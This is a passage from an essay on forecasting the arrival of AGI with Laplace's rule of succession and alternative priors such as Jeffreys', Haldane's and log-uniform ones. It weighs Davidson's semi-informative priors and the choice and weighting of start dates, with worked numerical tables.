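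They also noticed a problem with the late end of the normal distribution, as Davidson acknowledges. The tail falls off so quickly that the longer AGI takes, the more confident a forecaster becomes that it will arrive within the next year. Suppose she centres a normal distribution on 2070, again with a standard deviation of twenty years. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2470, she would give it a 63 percent chance of arriving within the next year. The Pareto distribution avoids this because the yearly chance it gives falls as years pass without AGI.

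### Scale invariance soon after the start

Davidson thinks the Pareto distribution is right for the distant future but wrong for the early years. Its defining property is scale invariance, which means that the chance of success before the elapsed time doubles doesn't depend on how much time has elapsed. After thirty years of failure, success in the next thirty years is therefore as likely as success in the next year was after one year of failure. With an exponent of 1, both chances are 50 percent.

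This might be reasonable after thirty years, but Davidson argues that it is clearly too high after one. Even apart from the first year's failure, people in 1957 had reason to expect a long wait, because very ambitious research rarely succeeds within a couple of years. Scale invariance excludes this reason because it makes past failure the only ground for doubt. Once a project has taken far longer than anyone expected, past failure is the main ground for doubt, and Davidson accepts scale invariance in that case.

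Dimensional analysis doesn't answer this objection to the Pareto distribution. The argument works only if T is the only relevant length of time, and Davidson argues that there is a second, which is how long we would have expected AGI to take if asked before anyone had tried to build it. The chance can then also depend on the ratio between the two.

His remedy is to choose the length of a trial and the chance of success on the first one together. *Semi-Informative Priors*, for example, sets a 10 percent chance of AGI in the first twenty years of effort. With one virtual success, this requires 180 virtual failures if trials last a year and 2,160 if they last a month. The chance for the ten years after 2026 is 3.8 percent either way. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, he makes the same point about nuclear war. If the evidence suggests a chance of 1 in 50 for the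 first year, it suggests about 1 in 600 for the first month, so any sensible way of choosing the first-trial chance adjusts to the unit automatically.

Jonas Moss, whose proposal Sevilla and Erdil describe, instead keeps the flat prior but applies it only to the unit of time that the forecaster considers natural. Forecasts in other units are converted from that one. If the natural unit is a decade, for example, every chance of getting through a decade without AGI is equally likely at the start, and the chance of getting through a single year is the tenth root of the chance for a decade. Ada and Byron could keep counting in decades and years, as long as they agreed on which unit got the flat prior.

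This gives t/(T + d + t) again, where d is now the natural unit and t can be any length of time, including a fraction of d. Davidson's example fits the same formula with d equal to 180 years. In each case, before work began, the forecaster would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within d.

| Prior | d | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 0 | 1 in 71 | 12.5% |
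| Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 1 year | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| Moss's method with a natural unit of ten years | 10 years | 1 in 81 | 11.1% |
| Davidson's example | 180 years | 1 in 251 | 3.8% |

Sevilla and Erdil call Moss's approach reasonable, but object that it still depends on choosing a unit. Some events have an obvious unit, such as days for sunrises or casts for fishing. AI research doesn't, so a forecaster who uses Moss's method for AGI has to decide how far away AGI seemed in 1956. If she would have given even odds of success within a year or a decade, her estimate is close to Laplace's figure, but if she would have given even odds only for a century or two, it is far lower.

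## Jeffreys, Haldane and log-uniform priors compared

Laplace's rule and its time-invariant version both start from one virtual success. Harold Jeffreys' prior starts from half a success, and J. B. S. Haldane's starts from none. All three can give forecasts that stay the same whether we count in days or decades, so we can't choose between them on that basis. But Jeffreys' prior makes AGI in 2027 only half as likely as Laplace's does, and Haldane's gives no usable answer.

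### Leaving the number of virtual successes open

Suppose the prior on the rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1), where *a* is the number of virtual successes. If *a* is 1, the curve is flat. If *a* is 0, it is 1/λ, the log-uniform prior. The calculation is the same as for the flat prior, except that after T years without AGI the area under the curve is proportional to T^(−a) instead of 1/T. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the next t years is then:

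(1 + t/T)^(−a)

Sevilla and Erdil give the same formula for real successes, with S in place of *a*. Over a short period *t*, the chance that AGI arrives is close to *a* × t/T, so after seventy years the yearly chance is about *a*/70.

Setting *a* to 1/2 is a compromise between the flat and log-uniform priors. It gives each tenfold range of rates about 3.2 times as much weight as the range below it. The flat prior gives each range ten times as much weight as the one below, and the log-uniform prior gives them all equal weight.

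The figures below come from the formula with T = 70, not from any published forecast. The row for 1/4 does not correspond to any well-known prior, but it passes the units test as well as the others do.

| Prior | *a* | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the rate (Laplace) | 1 | 1 in 71 | 12.5% | 70 years |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1 in 141 | 6.5% | 210 years |
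| No standard name | 1/4 | 1 in 282 | 3.3% | 1,050 years |
| Haldane, or log-uniform on the rate | 0 | No usable answer | No usable answer | No usable answer |

Going from Laplace's one virtual success to Jeffreys' half of one halves the chance that AGI arrives in the next few years but triples the median wait. The difference is even larger for the distant future. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after another thousand years is about 7 percent with Laplace's prior and 26 percent with Jeffreys'.

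Davidson says that Laplace's rule leads people to expect something that has lasted Y years to last about another Y, and that half a virtual success would make this about another 2Y. But the formula's median for half a virtual success is 3Y, because the chance of no success falls to one half only when the total time is four times the time already elapsed. Davidson may have taken the reciprocal of the yearly chance, which is 2Y here and happens to equal the median when *a* is 1. The chance of success within the next 2Y years is 42 percent, a figure he gives in a footnote about a similar case.

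### Jeffreys' prior and the problem of labels

A flat prior on the monthly chance of AGI isn't flat on the yearly chance, and the same problem arises with any nonlinear rescaling of p. Two forecasters with the same information can disagree just because one puts a flat prior on p and the other puts it on p², the chance of two successes in a row.

In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, Jeffreys (1946) offered a rule that gives both forecasters the same beliefs. It weights a range of values by how easily data could distinguish one end from the other. For example, in a thousand trials we would expect about 1 success if p is 0.001 and about 11 if p is 0.011, so we could probably tell which value was right. We would expect about 500 successes if p is 0.50 and 510 if p is 0.51, a gap that luck could easily produce. The two ranges are equally wide, but the first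 gets more weight. Relabelling p doesn't change how easily data can distinguish two possibilities, so it doesn't change the prior.

For a fixed number of trials, Jeffreys' rule gives a prior density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). This prior puts about 6.4 percent of the probability on values of p below 0.01 and only 0.64 percent on values between 0.50 and 0.51, while Laplace's prior puts 1 percent on each. After seventy yearly failures, it gives a 1 in 142 chance that AGI arrives in 2027. For a rate λ, with events counted over a fixed period, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√λ, so *a* is again 1/2.

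This solves the problem of labels, but the reason for choosing one half is how precisely a count of successes can measure an unknown chance, which has nothing to do with inventions. That precision has no obvious bearing on whether AGI is more likely to take fifty years or five hundred.

### The same record under two plans

Jeffreys' rule also makes the prior depend on how someone planned to collect the data. Suppose two anglers fish at the same lake, and each catches her first fish on her twelfth cast. One had planned to make exactly twelve casts, and the other had planned to stop at her first catch. Jeffreys' rule gives them different priors, even though their records are identical and their plans don't affect the chance of catching a fish on any cast.

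The rule nevertheless gives them different priors. The angler who planned twelve casts gets Beta(1/2, 1/2), so her estimate for the next cast is 1.5/13, or 11.5 percent. The angler who planned to stop at her first catch gets a prior with no virtual successes and half a virtual failure, so her estimate is 1/12.5, or 8 percent. The priors differ because the rule averages over all the results each plan might have produced, including results neither angler saw.

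Lindley (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, considers this an error that Jeffreys might have recognised. Lindley, who attended Jeffreys' lectures at Cambridge in the 1940s, argues that Jeffreys thought of a chance as something real, and that ignorance of it shouldn't depend on how someone intends to study it. Christian Robert and his colleagues agree in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that this is the standard example of how Jeffreys' rule can violate the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data.

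The problem is serious for AGI because AI research looks more like the second angler's plan. The researchers at Dartmouth planned to keep working until they succeeded, rather than to work for a fixed number of years and then count successes. Under that plan, Jeffreys' rule sets *a* to 0, and seventy years of failure then produce no forecast.

A forecaster could describe the plan as watching for seventy years but stopping early if AGI arrived. For that plan, the rule gives about a 0.6 percent chance for 2027, slightly below the table's 0.7 percent. But she would have to invent the seventy-year limit after the fact, and she would need a new prior next year. The usual value of one half therefore depends on a description of the data that doesn't suit AI research very well.

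### Haldane's prior and the jar of chemicals

Haldane's prior on p is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It makes the estimated chance equal to the fraction of trials that have succeeded, the method that made someone in 1957 certain that AGI wouldn't arrive in 1958. When p is small, the prior is almost proportional to 1/p, so it weights low chances the same way the log-uniform prior weights low rates.

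The physicist Edwin Jaynes derived Haldane's prior in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) by imagining a large number of people who hold different opinions about the chance of success because they have read different newspapers. They all then learn the same new fact and update by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Jaynes calls the population as a whole completely ignorant if the number of people in every range of opinion stays the same, with as many entering each range as leaving it. This happens only if opinions are spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, which is Haldane's prior.

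Jaynes thought Haldane's prior matched the way scientists reason. Suppose a chemist finds an unlabelled jar and sees that a small sample of the contents dissolves in water. She will conclude that the rest would too. Laplace's rule gives only a two in three chance that the next sample dissolves, which seems much too low.

The chemist's conclusion is reasonable because samples of a pure compound nearly always behave alike, so p is almost certainly close to 0 or 1. The same inference would be a mistake for AGI, because we have no similar reason to think that one failed year of research settles whether the next will fail. Many successful projects failed for years first.

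Jaynes accepted that his prior, which is the same as Haldane's, breaks down when every trial has had the same result. The posterior's weight then piles up at one end and has no finite total. He suggested using Laplace's uniform prior when we know that both success and failure are physically possible, because adding one success and one failure to Haldane's prior produces that prior.

AGI seems to meet this condition because, as Davidson points out, human beings already prove that a generally intelligent system can exist. Knowing that success is possible rules out a p of exactly 0 but leaves the infinite weight just above 0. Observing a success would also multiply the probability of p = 1/100 relative to p = 1/1,000 by ten. Human brains give us no such evidence about the yearly chance that researchers will succeed. So Jaynes's argument explains what Laplace's virtual success represents but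 doesn't justify assuming one for AGI.

### A log-uniform prior on the arrival date

Some forecasters find it easier to think about when AGI will arrive than about its arrival rate. They might not know whether it will take decades, centuries or millennia, and give each the same weight. This is a log-uniform prior on the waiting time. If w is the number of years from 1956 to AGI, the prior density is proportional to 1/w, so a wait of 70 to 140 years gets as much weight as one of 140 to 280.

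A log-uniform prior on the rate λ implies a log-uniform prior on the arrival time w. For a given λ, the probability density of the arrival time is λe^(−λw). To average over the prior on the rate, we multiply by 1/λ and integrate over all positive λ. The λs cancel, leaving the integral of e^(−λw), which is 1/w, the log-uniform density.

The Haldane prior puts infinite weight on low rates, and the log-uniform prior has the same problem with late dates. It gives every doubling of the wait equal weight, and infinitely many doublings are still to come, so the next century gets a probability of zero. Seventy years without AGI rule out the very short waits, which also had infinite weight, but the infinite weight on long waits remains.

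A forecaster can fix this by naming a latest date, L years after 1956, by which she is certain that AGI will have arrived. The chance of AGI in the next t years is then

ln(1 + t/T) / ln(L/T)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 2027, the numerator is ln(71/70), or about 0.0142. With a limit of 1,000 years, the denominator is ln(1,000/70), or about 2.66, and dividing gives 0.53 percent.

| Latest date | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median wait |
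|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years after 1956 | 1.35% | 12.7% | 48 years |
| 1,000 years after 1956 | 0.53% | 5.0% | 195 years |
| 10,000 years after 1956 | 0.29% | 2.7% | 767 years |

The limit of 200 years gives almost the same chance of AGI in the next decade as Laplace's rule, and the limit of 10,000 years gives less than a quarter of that chance. Choosing a latest date is in effect another way of choosing *a*. The current yearly chance equals Laplace's if the limit is about 190 years after 1956, and Jeffreys' if it is about 520 years after. The log-uniform prior can therefore help someone decide between Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' prior only if they can say which of those dates is more reasonable.

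The limit also affects how the yearly chance changes. With Laplace's or Jeffreys' prior, it falls every year that AGI doesn't arrive. With a latest date, it falls at first and then rises, because the remaining probability has to fit into less and less time. If the limit is 200 years, the yearly chance stops falling around 2030 and approaches certainty just before 2156. The rise would make sense if we had a good reason to think AGI couldn't take longer than that, but it would be strange if we had chosen the date only to make the total finite.

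Davidson makes a similar objection. He accepts uniform and log-uniform distributions only when there is a real end-point, because an arbitrary end-point makes the probability in every earlier period arbitrary too. Counting years since 1956 doesn't provide a real end-point. He also warns against forcing a long-tailed distribution to fit an end-point. In his example, someone is 90 percent sure that AGI will need no more than twenty tenfold increases in computation. If the distribution is made to fit that belief with one virtual success, more than half of the probability falls within the first three increases.

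### A check that doesn't use a prior

If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on its chance per trial. For example, if none of 300 patients has had a bad reaction to a drug, the bound is about 1 percent.

The three comes from finding the value of p that would make n failures in a row only 5 percent likely, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so np must be about 3.

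For seventy years without AGI, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/70, or 4.3 percent a year, and the exact figure is 4.2 percent. If the yearly chance had always been higher than that, seventy years without AGI would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the yearly chance is lower, because that probability depends on a prior. With Laplace's prior, there is a 95 percent probability that the yearly chance is below 4.1 percent, and with Jeffreys' prior the bound is 2.7 percent.

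Both priors pass the check, but so would many others. The probability of seventy failures in a row is 38 percent if the yearly chance is 1 in 72, 61 percent if it is 1 in 142, and 93 percent if it is 1 in 1,000, so none of these rates would make the record surprising. The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the yearly chance. It therefore counts against the view that AGI has had a one in ten chance every year since 1956, but not against the view that it will take ten thousand years.

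### Can any prior express ignorance?

Jaynes thought that a prior can express ignorance, though one might doubt this because each prior comes from a different reasonable-sounding idea of what it means to know nothing. He compared people who reject complete ignorance because nobody is ever in that state to people who reject Euclidean geometry because physical points don't exist. He thought the idea is as unavoidable in a theory of reasoning as zero is in arithmetic, and that if it is vague, we should define it better.

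His definition relies on changes that shouldn't affect the prior. For a rate λ, he uses the same change of units as Sevilla and Erdil, and imagines two people whose watches run at different speeds. He argues that if both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same function as their prior, which has to be 1/λ.

The philosopher of science John Norton disputes this in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), pointing out that the two people know how their units are related. If one measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first number will be a sixtieth of the second. Their situations are therefore not perfectly symmetrical, and Jaynes has to assume that the difference is too small to matter.

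Norton is right that there is a difference, though it is hard to see how anyone could learn about AGI from knowing that a minute has sixty seconds. A more damaging objection is that other powers of λ also give both people the same forecasts. Jaynes's condition singles out 1/λ only because it requires the curve itself to stay the same, and two forecasters can agree without that.

Norton has a broader argument that doesn't depend on watches. He uses an old puzzle about a glass of wine and water, in which we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our belief evenly over that ratio, there is a two-in-three chance that the glass holds more water than wine. But we could equally spread it over the ratio of wine to water, which is also between 1/2 and 2, and then the chance is one in three. The two descriptions are identical except that "water" and "wine" are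 swapped, so we have no reason to call either one the natural one.

A prior proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio, gives an even chance under both descriptions. But Norton notes that infinitely many other priors also treat the two descriptions alike. Symmetry therefore rules out the flat prior here but doesn't determine which prior should replace it.

The same thing happens with AGI if we describe it by its average wait, 1/λ, instead of its rate. A flat prior on the average wait amounts to setting *a* to −1, which gives even more weight to low rates than Haldane's prior and also produces no forecast. It is hard to argue that ignorance about how often AGI arrives should give a forecast of 1 in 71, while ignorance about how long it takes should give none.

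Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He would instead assign the same non-numerical degree of belief to every outcome that might or might not happen, and to each of its parts. Someone completely ignorant about AGI would then believe that it will arrive in 2027 to the same degree as that it will arrive any time before 2126. This may well describe complete ignorance accurately, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to prepare for either outcome.

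Jaynes comes closer to this position than his comparison with geometry suggests. He says that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to give a definite prior until someone specifies which changes would leave the problem the same. He also admits that these changes have limits, since nobody thinks a problem about atoms is equivalent to one about galaxies. Similar limits apply to the time scale of AGI. A person who had no idea of that time scale would have to take seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive within a microsecond of the start of the Dartmouth workshop.

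Jeffreys also claimed less for his prior than the word "uninformative" implies. In 1946 he presented his rule as suitable for "a large class of estimation problems", and he later came to see such priors as conventions rather than unique descriptions of ignorance. A convention can be useful when data are plentiful, because different conventions then give similar answers, but their answers differ when no successes have been recorded.

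Norton's case against a unique ignorance prior therefore seems strong, at least for AGI. A forecaster can still use probabilities and choose a prior because its consequences seem reasonable, but she then has to defend those consequences and can't claim to have assumed nothing.

### Davidson's case for one half to one

Davidson prefers values of *a* from 0.5 to 1, mainly because of how quickly a forecaster using them loses confidence as failures accumulate. Working on AGI made him less willing to trust priors that people recommend for their simplicity or symmetry.

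To test this, he imagines someone who initially gives AGI a 1 in 100 chance per year and then sees 50 or 100 years of failure.

| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 110 |

With 0.1 virtual successes, fifty failures cut the estimate to a sixth of what it was. Davidson thinks this drop is far too large, since fifty failures aren't surprising if the yearly chance is 1 in 100. With ten virtual successes, even a hundred failures barely change the estimate. He thinks the forecaster should have become more doubtful, because a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would produce a hundred failures in a row only about 37 percent of the time. He finds the results for one virtual success the most reasonable,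 followed by those for one half.

He also gives some weight to the shape of the prior. He thinks p is more likely to be between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000, which requires *a* to be no more than 1. His remaining reason is convenience. One virtual success makes the starting chance easier to interpret, because a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1 in N then has a median wait of N − 1 years.

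Sevilla and Erdil consider this the less well-motivated part of Davidson's method and would like a more rigorous treatment. His case against ten virtual successes seems convincing, because it would take a lot of evidence about similar projects to justify such confidence in the starting estimate. The lower limit is easier to dispute. Davidson says a very small *a* would suit someone who knew that AGI must be either very easy or very hard, which he thinks we don't know. But a forecaster might reasonably suspect that intelligence either depends on a simple trick, which researchers would have found within a few decades, or is too complicated to build for many centuries. She would want an *a* below one half, and seventy years of failure would push her strongly towards the second possibility.

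This disagreement matters more when a forecaster starts with a high chance of AGI in the first year. In Davidson's 2021 calculations, going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 11 percent if the first-year chance is one half, as it is for both Laplace and Jeffreys. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the same change lowers the chance by 2036 only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from the first few decades of failure.

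## When to start counting

The calculations so far count failed years from 1956. Changing the start date affects the results much more than changing the unit of time. Under Laplace's rule, the chance for the coming year is close to one over the number of failed years, so halving that number roughly doubles the chance. Someone who started counting in 1991 would have 35 failed years instead of 70, and would give AGI a 1 in 37 chance of arriving in 2027 instead of 1 in 72.

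The table applies the rule to five start dates, with the first trial always in the year after the start.

| Start date | Failed years | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Even chance by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 376 | 1 in 378 | 2.6% | 2403 |
| 1950 | 76 | 1 in 78 | 11.5% | 2103 |
| 1956 | 70 | 1 in 72 | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 2000 | 26 | 1 in 28 | 27% | 2053 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 in 16 | 40% | 2041 |

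Shifting the start date by a few years matters only if the record is short. A six-year shift from 1950 to 1956 raises the chance of AGI within ten years by less than one percentage point, but one from 2012 to 2018 would raise it from 40 to 53 percent.

Davidson tried start dates from 1800, for the industrial revolution, to 2000. Counting failures through the end of 2020, he got a 7 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036 with the 1800 start and 43 percent with the 2000 start. Counting failures through the end of 2026 lowers these to 4 and 27 percent. He didn't trust any of these figures because they all assume an even chance of success in the first year. The start date matters much less if that chance is lower.

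### What makes a good start date

Davidson's criterion is that failure before the start date should tell us very little about the chance of success after it. For example, the twenty years a bridge has stood are evidence about whether it will collapse next year, but the centuries before it was built are not. Epoch AI starts in 1956 for a similar reason. If nobody seriously tried to build AGI before then, the absence of AGI in those years tells us little.

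By this test, 1650 is too early. Davidson includes it because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols at about that time. Their work was a precursor of AI, but nobody could have built AGI in 1750, even if it turns out to be easy with modern computers. Someone who thinks AGI is a year away and someone who thinks it is a thousand years away would both have expected the eighteenth century to pass without it, so the fact that it did doesn't help us choose between their views.

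We could start counting in 1945, because of the first digital computer, or in 1950, because of Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. Hardly anyone was trying to build an intelligent machine in either year, so 1956 seems better, but the choice changes the estimate only slightly. The chance of AGI within ten years is 10.9 percent if we start in 1945, 11.5 percent if we start in 1950 and 12.3 percent if we start in 1956.

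Even 1956 might be slightly too early. Davidson suggests that anyone who thinks the field had no chance of success in its first ten years could start in 1966. That gives a 1 in 62 chance for 2027 and a 14.1 percent chance for the next ten years. He admits that the true chance wouldn't have jumped from zero in 1966, but again this has little effect on the forecast.

Later dates make a much bigger difference. The argument for starting in 2000 is about hardware. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated that matching the brain's performance on mental tasks would take about 10^15 calculations per second. Around 2000, a billion dollars could buy that much computing power for the first time. If AGI needs as much computation as a brain, researchers before 2000 were bound to fail, and their failures are not evidence of what people can do with better machines.

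The same argument could support an even later date, since nobody was spending a billion dollars on a computer for AI research in 2000. Davidson also considers a version in which developers have to run the first AGI for at least two weeks to fix its bugs. That would take about 10^21 calculations. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as many in 2020, so on this view the record of relevant failures is very short. He calls such hypotheses highly speculative and doesn't literally believe them.

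One could argue for starting the count in 2012 because the earlier failures were failures of other methods. In that year a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers soon switched to similar techniques. Davidson notes that spending on computation for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, though he doesn't propose 2012 as a start date.

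Both arguments depend on beliefs about how AI works, which the Laplace calculation was supposed to leave out. A person who went into isolation in 1956 wouldn't have known that AGI needed a brain's worth of computation, or that neural networks were the right approach. Davidson argues that someone so uncertain about the difficulty of AGI could reasonably think it very unlikely to arrive in the first few years, but not that it was still very unlikely to arrive in the 1980s. This seems right, and it makes 1956 the best single choice for someone who knows only the record. Later dates may still deserve some weight, because a forecaster in 1956 could have suspected that the machines of her time had far too little computing power.

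### Seven thousand years without AGI

One could also argue that 1956 is thousands of years too late. People have been trying to automate parts of their work since societies began, and AGI would automate all of it. AI researchers might be continuing that very old project, so Davidson considers counting from 5000 BC. Counting from then would give about 7,000 failed years, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 0.14 percent.

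This can't be right, because it treats every year as an equal trial. As Epoch AI points out, that would make the chance of building AGI in any ancient year the same as it is today. Technology advances much faster now than it did in the ancient world, so Davidson counts each ancient year as only a fraction of a trial.

He calculates the fraction in three ways. The first uses world population, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. A year with a twentieth of the average population of 1956 to 2020 counts as a twentieth of a trial, so twenty such years make one failure. The second uses the world economy's percentage growth in each year. The third uses growth in French GDP per person as a proxy for technological progress in the leading countries, since France has usable data and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

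Davidson thinks technological progress is the most relevant of these measures and population the least, but the more relevant ones are harder to measure. Income per person, for example, probably understates ancient progress, because better farming often led to more people instead of richer ones. For each measure, he scales the weights so that each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial on average.

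The trial counts in the middle three rows are his. The chances come from applying Laplace's rule at the end of 2026, with each year since 2020 counted as one trial.

| Weight given to years before 1956 | Trials before 1956 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 1 in 211 | 4.5% |
| Population | 168 | 1 in 240 | 4.0% |
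| Economic growth | 220 | 1 in 292 | 3.3% |
| One trial per year | About 6,950 | About 1 in 7,000 | 0.14% |

On average, 32 to 50 ancient years make up one trial. The three methods give similar answers. In Davidson's calculation, they cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 percent to between 5.3 and 7.3 percent.

But these weights still seem too high for the distant past. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of all the failures would come from before 1956, when there were almost no computers. A Roman who improved a water mill was automating work, but his failure to build AGI is no more evidence of its difficulty than the failures of the eighteenth century are. The weights measure how much technology in general was advancing, but we want to know how much of that work could have produced AGI, and for most of history probably none of it could.

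The weighted figures can also be used to set the chance of success in the first year. A virtual failure has the same effect as a real one, so adding 139 failures before 1956 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a first-year chance of 1 in 141 instead of 1 in 2. Someone who thinks ancient history is irrelevant might still find 1 in 141 more sensible for 1957.

### Spreading belief over several dates

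A forecaster who can't decide on a start date can divide her belief among several and average their forecasts. The years without AGI are evidence about which start date is right, so she has to update her initial weights before averaging.

Davidson shows that someone who refuses to update contradicts himself. In his example, Alex gives equal weight to two theories about a button and never changes those weights. Under one theory, each press has a 50 percent chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. He must therefore believe there is at least a 50 percent chance of silence on the first three presses. But if he takes the presses one at a time, he gives each a 25 percent chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is only 42 percent.

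Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to start dates of 1956 and 2012. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 1) that the first n trials all fail, which is 1/71 for the seventy failures since 1956 and 1/15 for the fourteen since 2012. She then updates her weights as the angler did.

| Start date | Weight before | Chance of the failures | Weight after | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 50% | 1/71 | 17% | 1 in 72 |
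| 2012 | 50% | 1/15 | 83% | 1 in 16 |

Averaging with the new weights gives a 5.4 percent chance of AGI in 2027, compared with 3.8 percent if she leaves the weights equal. The chance by the end of 2036 is 35 percent instead of 26 percent.

If a forecaster starts with equal weight on all five dates in the first table and then updates on AGI not having arrived yet, 2012 ends up with half the weight, 2000 with 28 percent and 1650 with 2 percent. The chance of AGI arriving in 2027 is then 4.4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent if the five dates' estimates are simply averaged.

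Updating on seventy years of failure makes her more optimistic than the plain average. Updating usually has the opposite effect, because the hypotheses that made failure likely in the past also make it likely in the future. For example, when Davidson gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, updating raised the weight on the lower one to 83 percent and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13 to 10 percent. A late start date is an exception because it makes past failure unsurprising and success soon quite likely. Davidson found a small effect of this kind when he added a hypothesis with a very late start to one that began in 1956. The chance was 13 percent with fixed weights and 14 percent with updated ones.

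Each additional year without AGI reduces the weight on the later start date. At the end of 2020, the same calculation would have given 2012 a weight of 88 percent. Someone counting from 2012 would have given AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, compared with 8.5 percent for someone counting from 1956. Since AGI didn't arrive, the weight on 2012 has fallen to 83 percent.

### What the late date assumes about earlier years

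The calculation gives the 2012 start date 83 percent only because it assumes that AGI had no chance of arriving before then. Under that assumption, the 56 failures from 1957 to 2012 were certain, so they don't count against the 2012 date. But Davidson's criterion requires only that the earlier failures be weak evidence about the later chance of success, which could also be true if researchers before 2012 had a real chance of succeeding by some other method.

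Suppose the years up to 2012 had their own unknown yearly chance of success, unrelated to the chance afterwards, and we apply Laplace's rule to each period separately. Under the late-date hypothesis, the chance of 56 failures in the first period is 1/57 and the chance of 14 in the second is 1/15, so the chance of both is 1/855. This is much lower than the 1/71 chance of 70 failures in a single period starting in 1956. The weight on 2012 therefore drops to 8 percent, and the chance of AGI in 2027 drops to 1.8 percent. If the earlier period instead had an even chance of passing without AGI, the weight on 2012 would be 70 percent and the chance of AGI in 2027 would be 4.8 percent.

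A forecaster who starts counting in 2012 has to say whether she thinks AGI was possible in 1980. She can ignore the earlier failures when she forecasts 2027 if she thinks AGI was impossible then, or if she thinks it was possible but for reasons unrelated to those that apply now. These two views have very different effects on how much weight the 2012 start date should get.

A further problem with the first view is that if AGI was impossible until 2012, it might still be impossible now, perhaps because it needs far better hardware or an idea nobody has had. Suppose she adds 2040 as a third start date and gives all three equal weight. If nobody could succeed before 2040, seventy years of failure were certain, so updating on those failures raises that date's weight to 93 percent. The chance of AGI in 2027 falls to 0.4 percent, and the chance by the end of 2036 to 2.6 percent.

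The 0.4 percent figure isn't necessarily right. The equal weight on 2040 is arbitrary, and the shift is so large partly because Laplace's rule makes a long run of failures very improbable for any past start date. But a forecaster who considers late start dates has no good reason to stop at the present. If she includes only past dates, she assumes that whatever AGI requires is already in place.

### Choosing a date after seeing the progress

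People suggest starting in 2012 because of what AI systems have done since then, but nobody at Dartmouth could have named that year. This makes it hard to choose a fair initial weight, which has to reflect what the date deserved before the evidence came in. Davidson warns against giving a hypothesis a low initial weight because it made early success likely, since the update already penalises it for that. Giving a date a high initial weight because AI has recently improved has a similar problem. If 2012 gets an initial weight of 10 percent and 1956 gets the rest, the final weight on 2012 is 34 percent and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 3.1 percent, instead of 5.4 percent.

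Choosing the date this way can also count the same evidence twice. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 changes the odds of AGI in 2027 from 1:71 to 1:15, an almost fivefold increase. That may be a reasonable response to recent progress. But if the forecaster also decides that this progress is three times as probable if AGI is a year away as if it isn't, and triples the odds again for that reason, she gets a chance of 17 percent. If she had started from 1956 and only tripled the odds, she would have got 4 percent.

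Earlier progress in AI also looked like a new beginning. In 1985, companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. A forecaster who used Laplace's rule that year and treated 1980 as the real start of AI would have given AGI a 63 percent chance of arriving by the end of 1995.

Restarting the count regularly would have made the forecasts even worse. If someone had restarted every ten years from 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving in each decade. It would have implied a chance of about 1 in 19 million of seven decades without AGI, compared with 1 in 71 for someone who kept counting from 1956. The latest restart could still be the correct one, but a forecaster needs a reason for it that wouldn't have applied equally well to the earlier ones.

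The hardware argument for 2000 is better in this respect. Someone in 1956 with an estimate of the brain's computing power could have decided to start counting when computers matched it, without knowing when that would happen, what AI systems would be able to do by then, or which research would succeed. Davidson's summary of his central estimate puts 15 percent of the initial weight on 2000 and 85 percent on 1956. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Laplace's rule changes those weights to 32 and 68 percent, assuming that a start date of 2000 means AGI was impossible before then. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 2.1 percent, or about 1 in 48.

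## What counts as a failed trial

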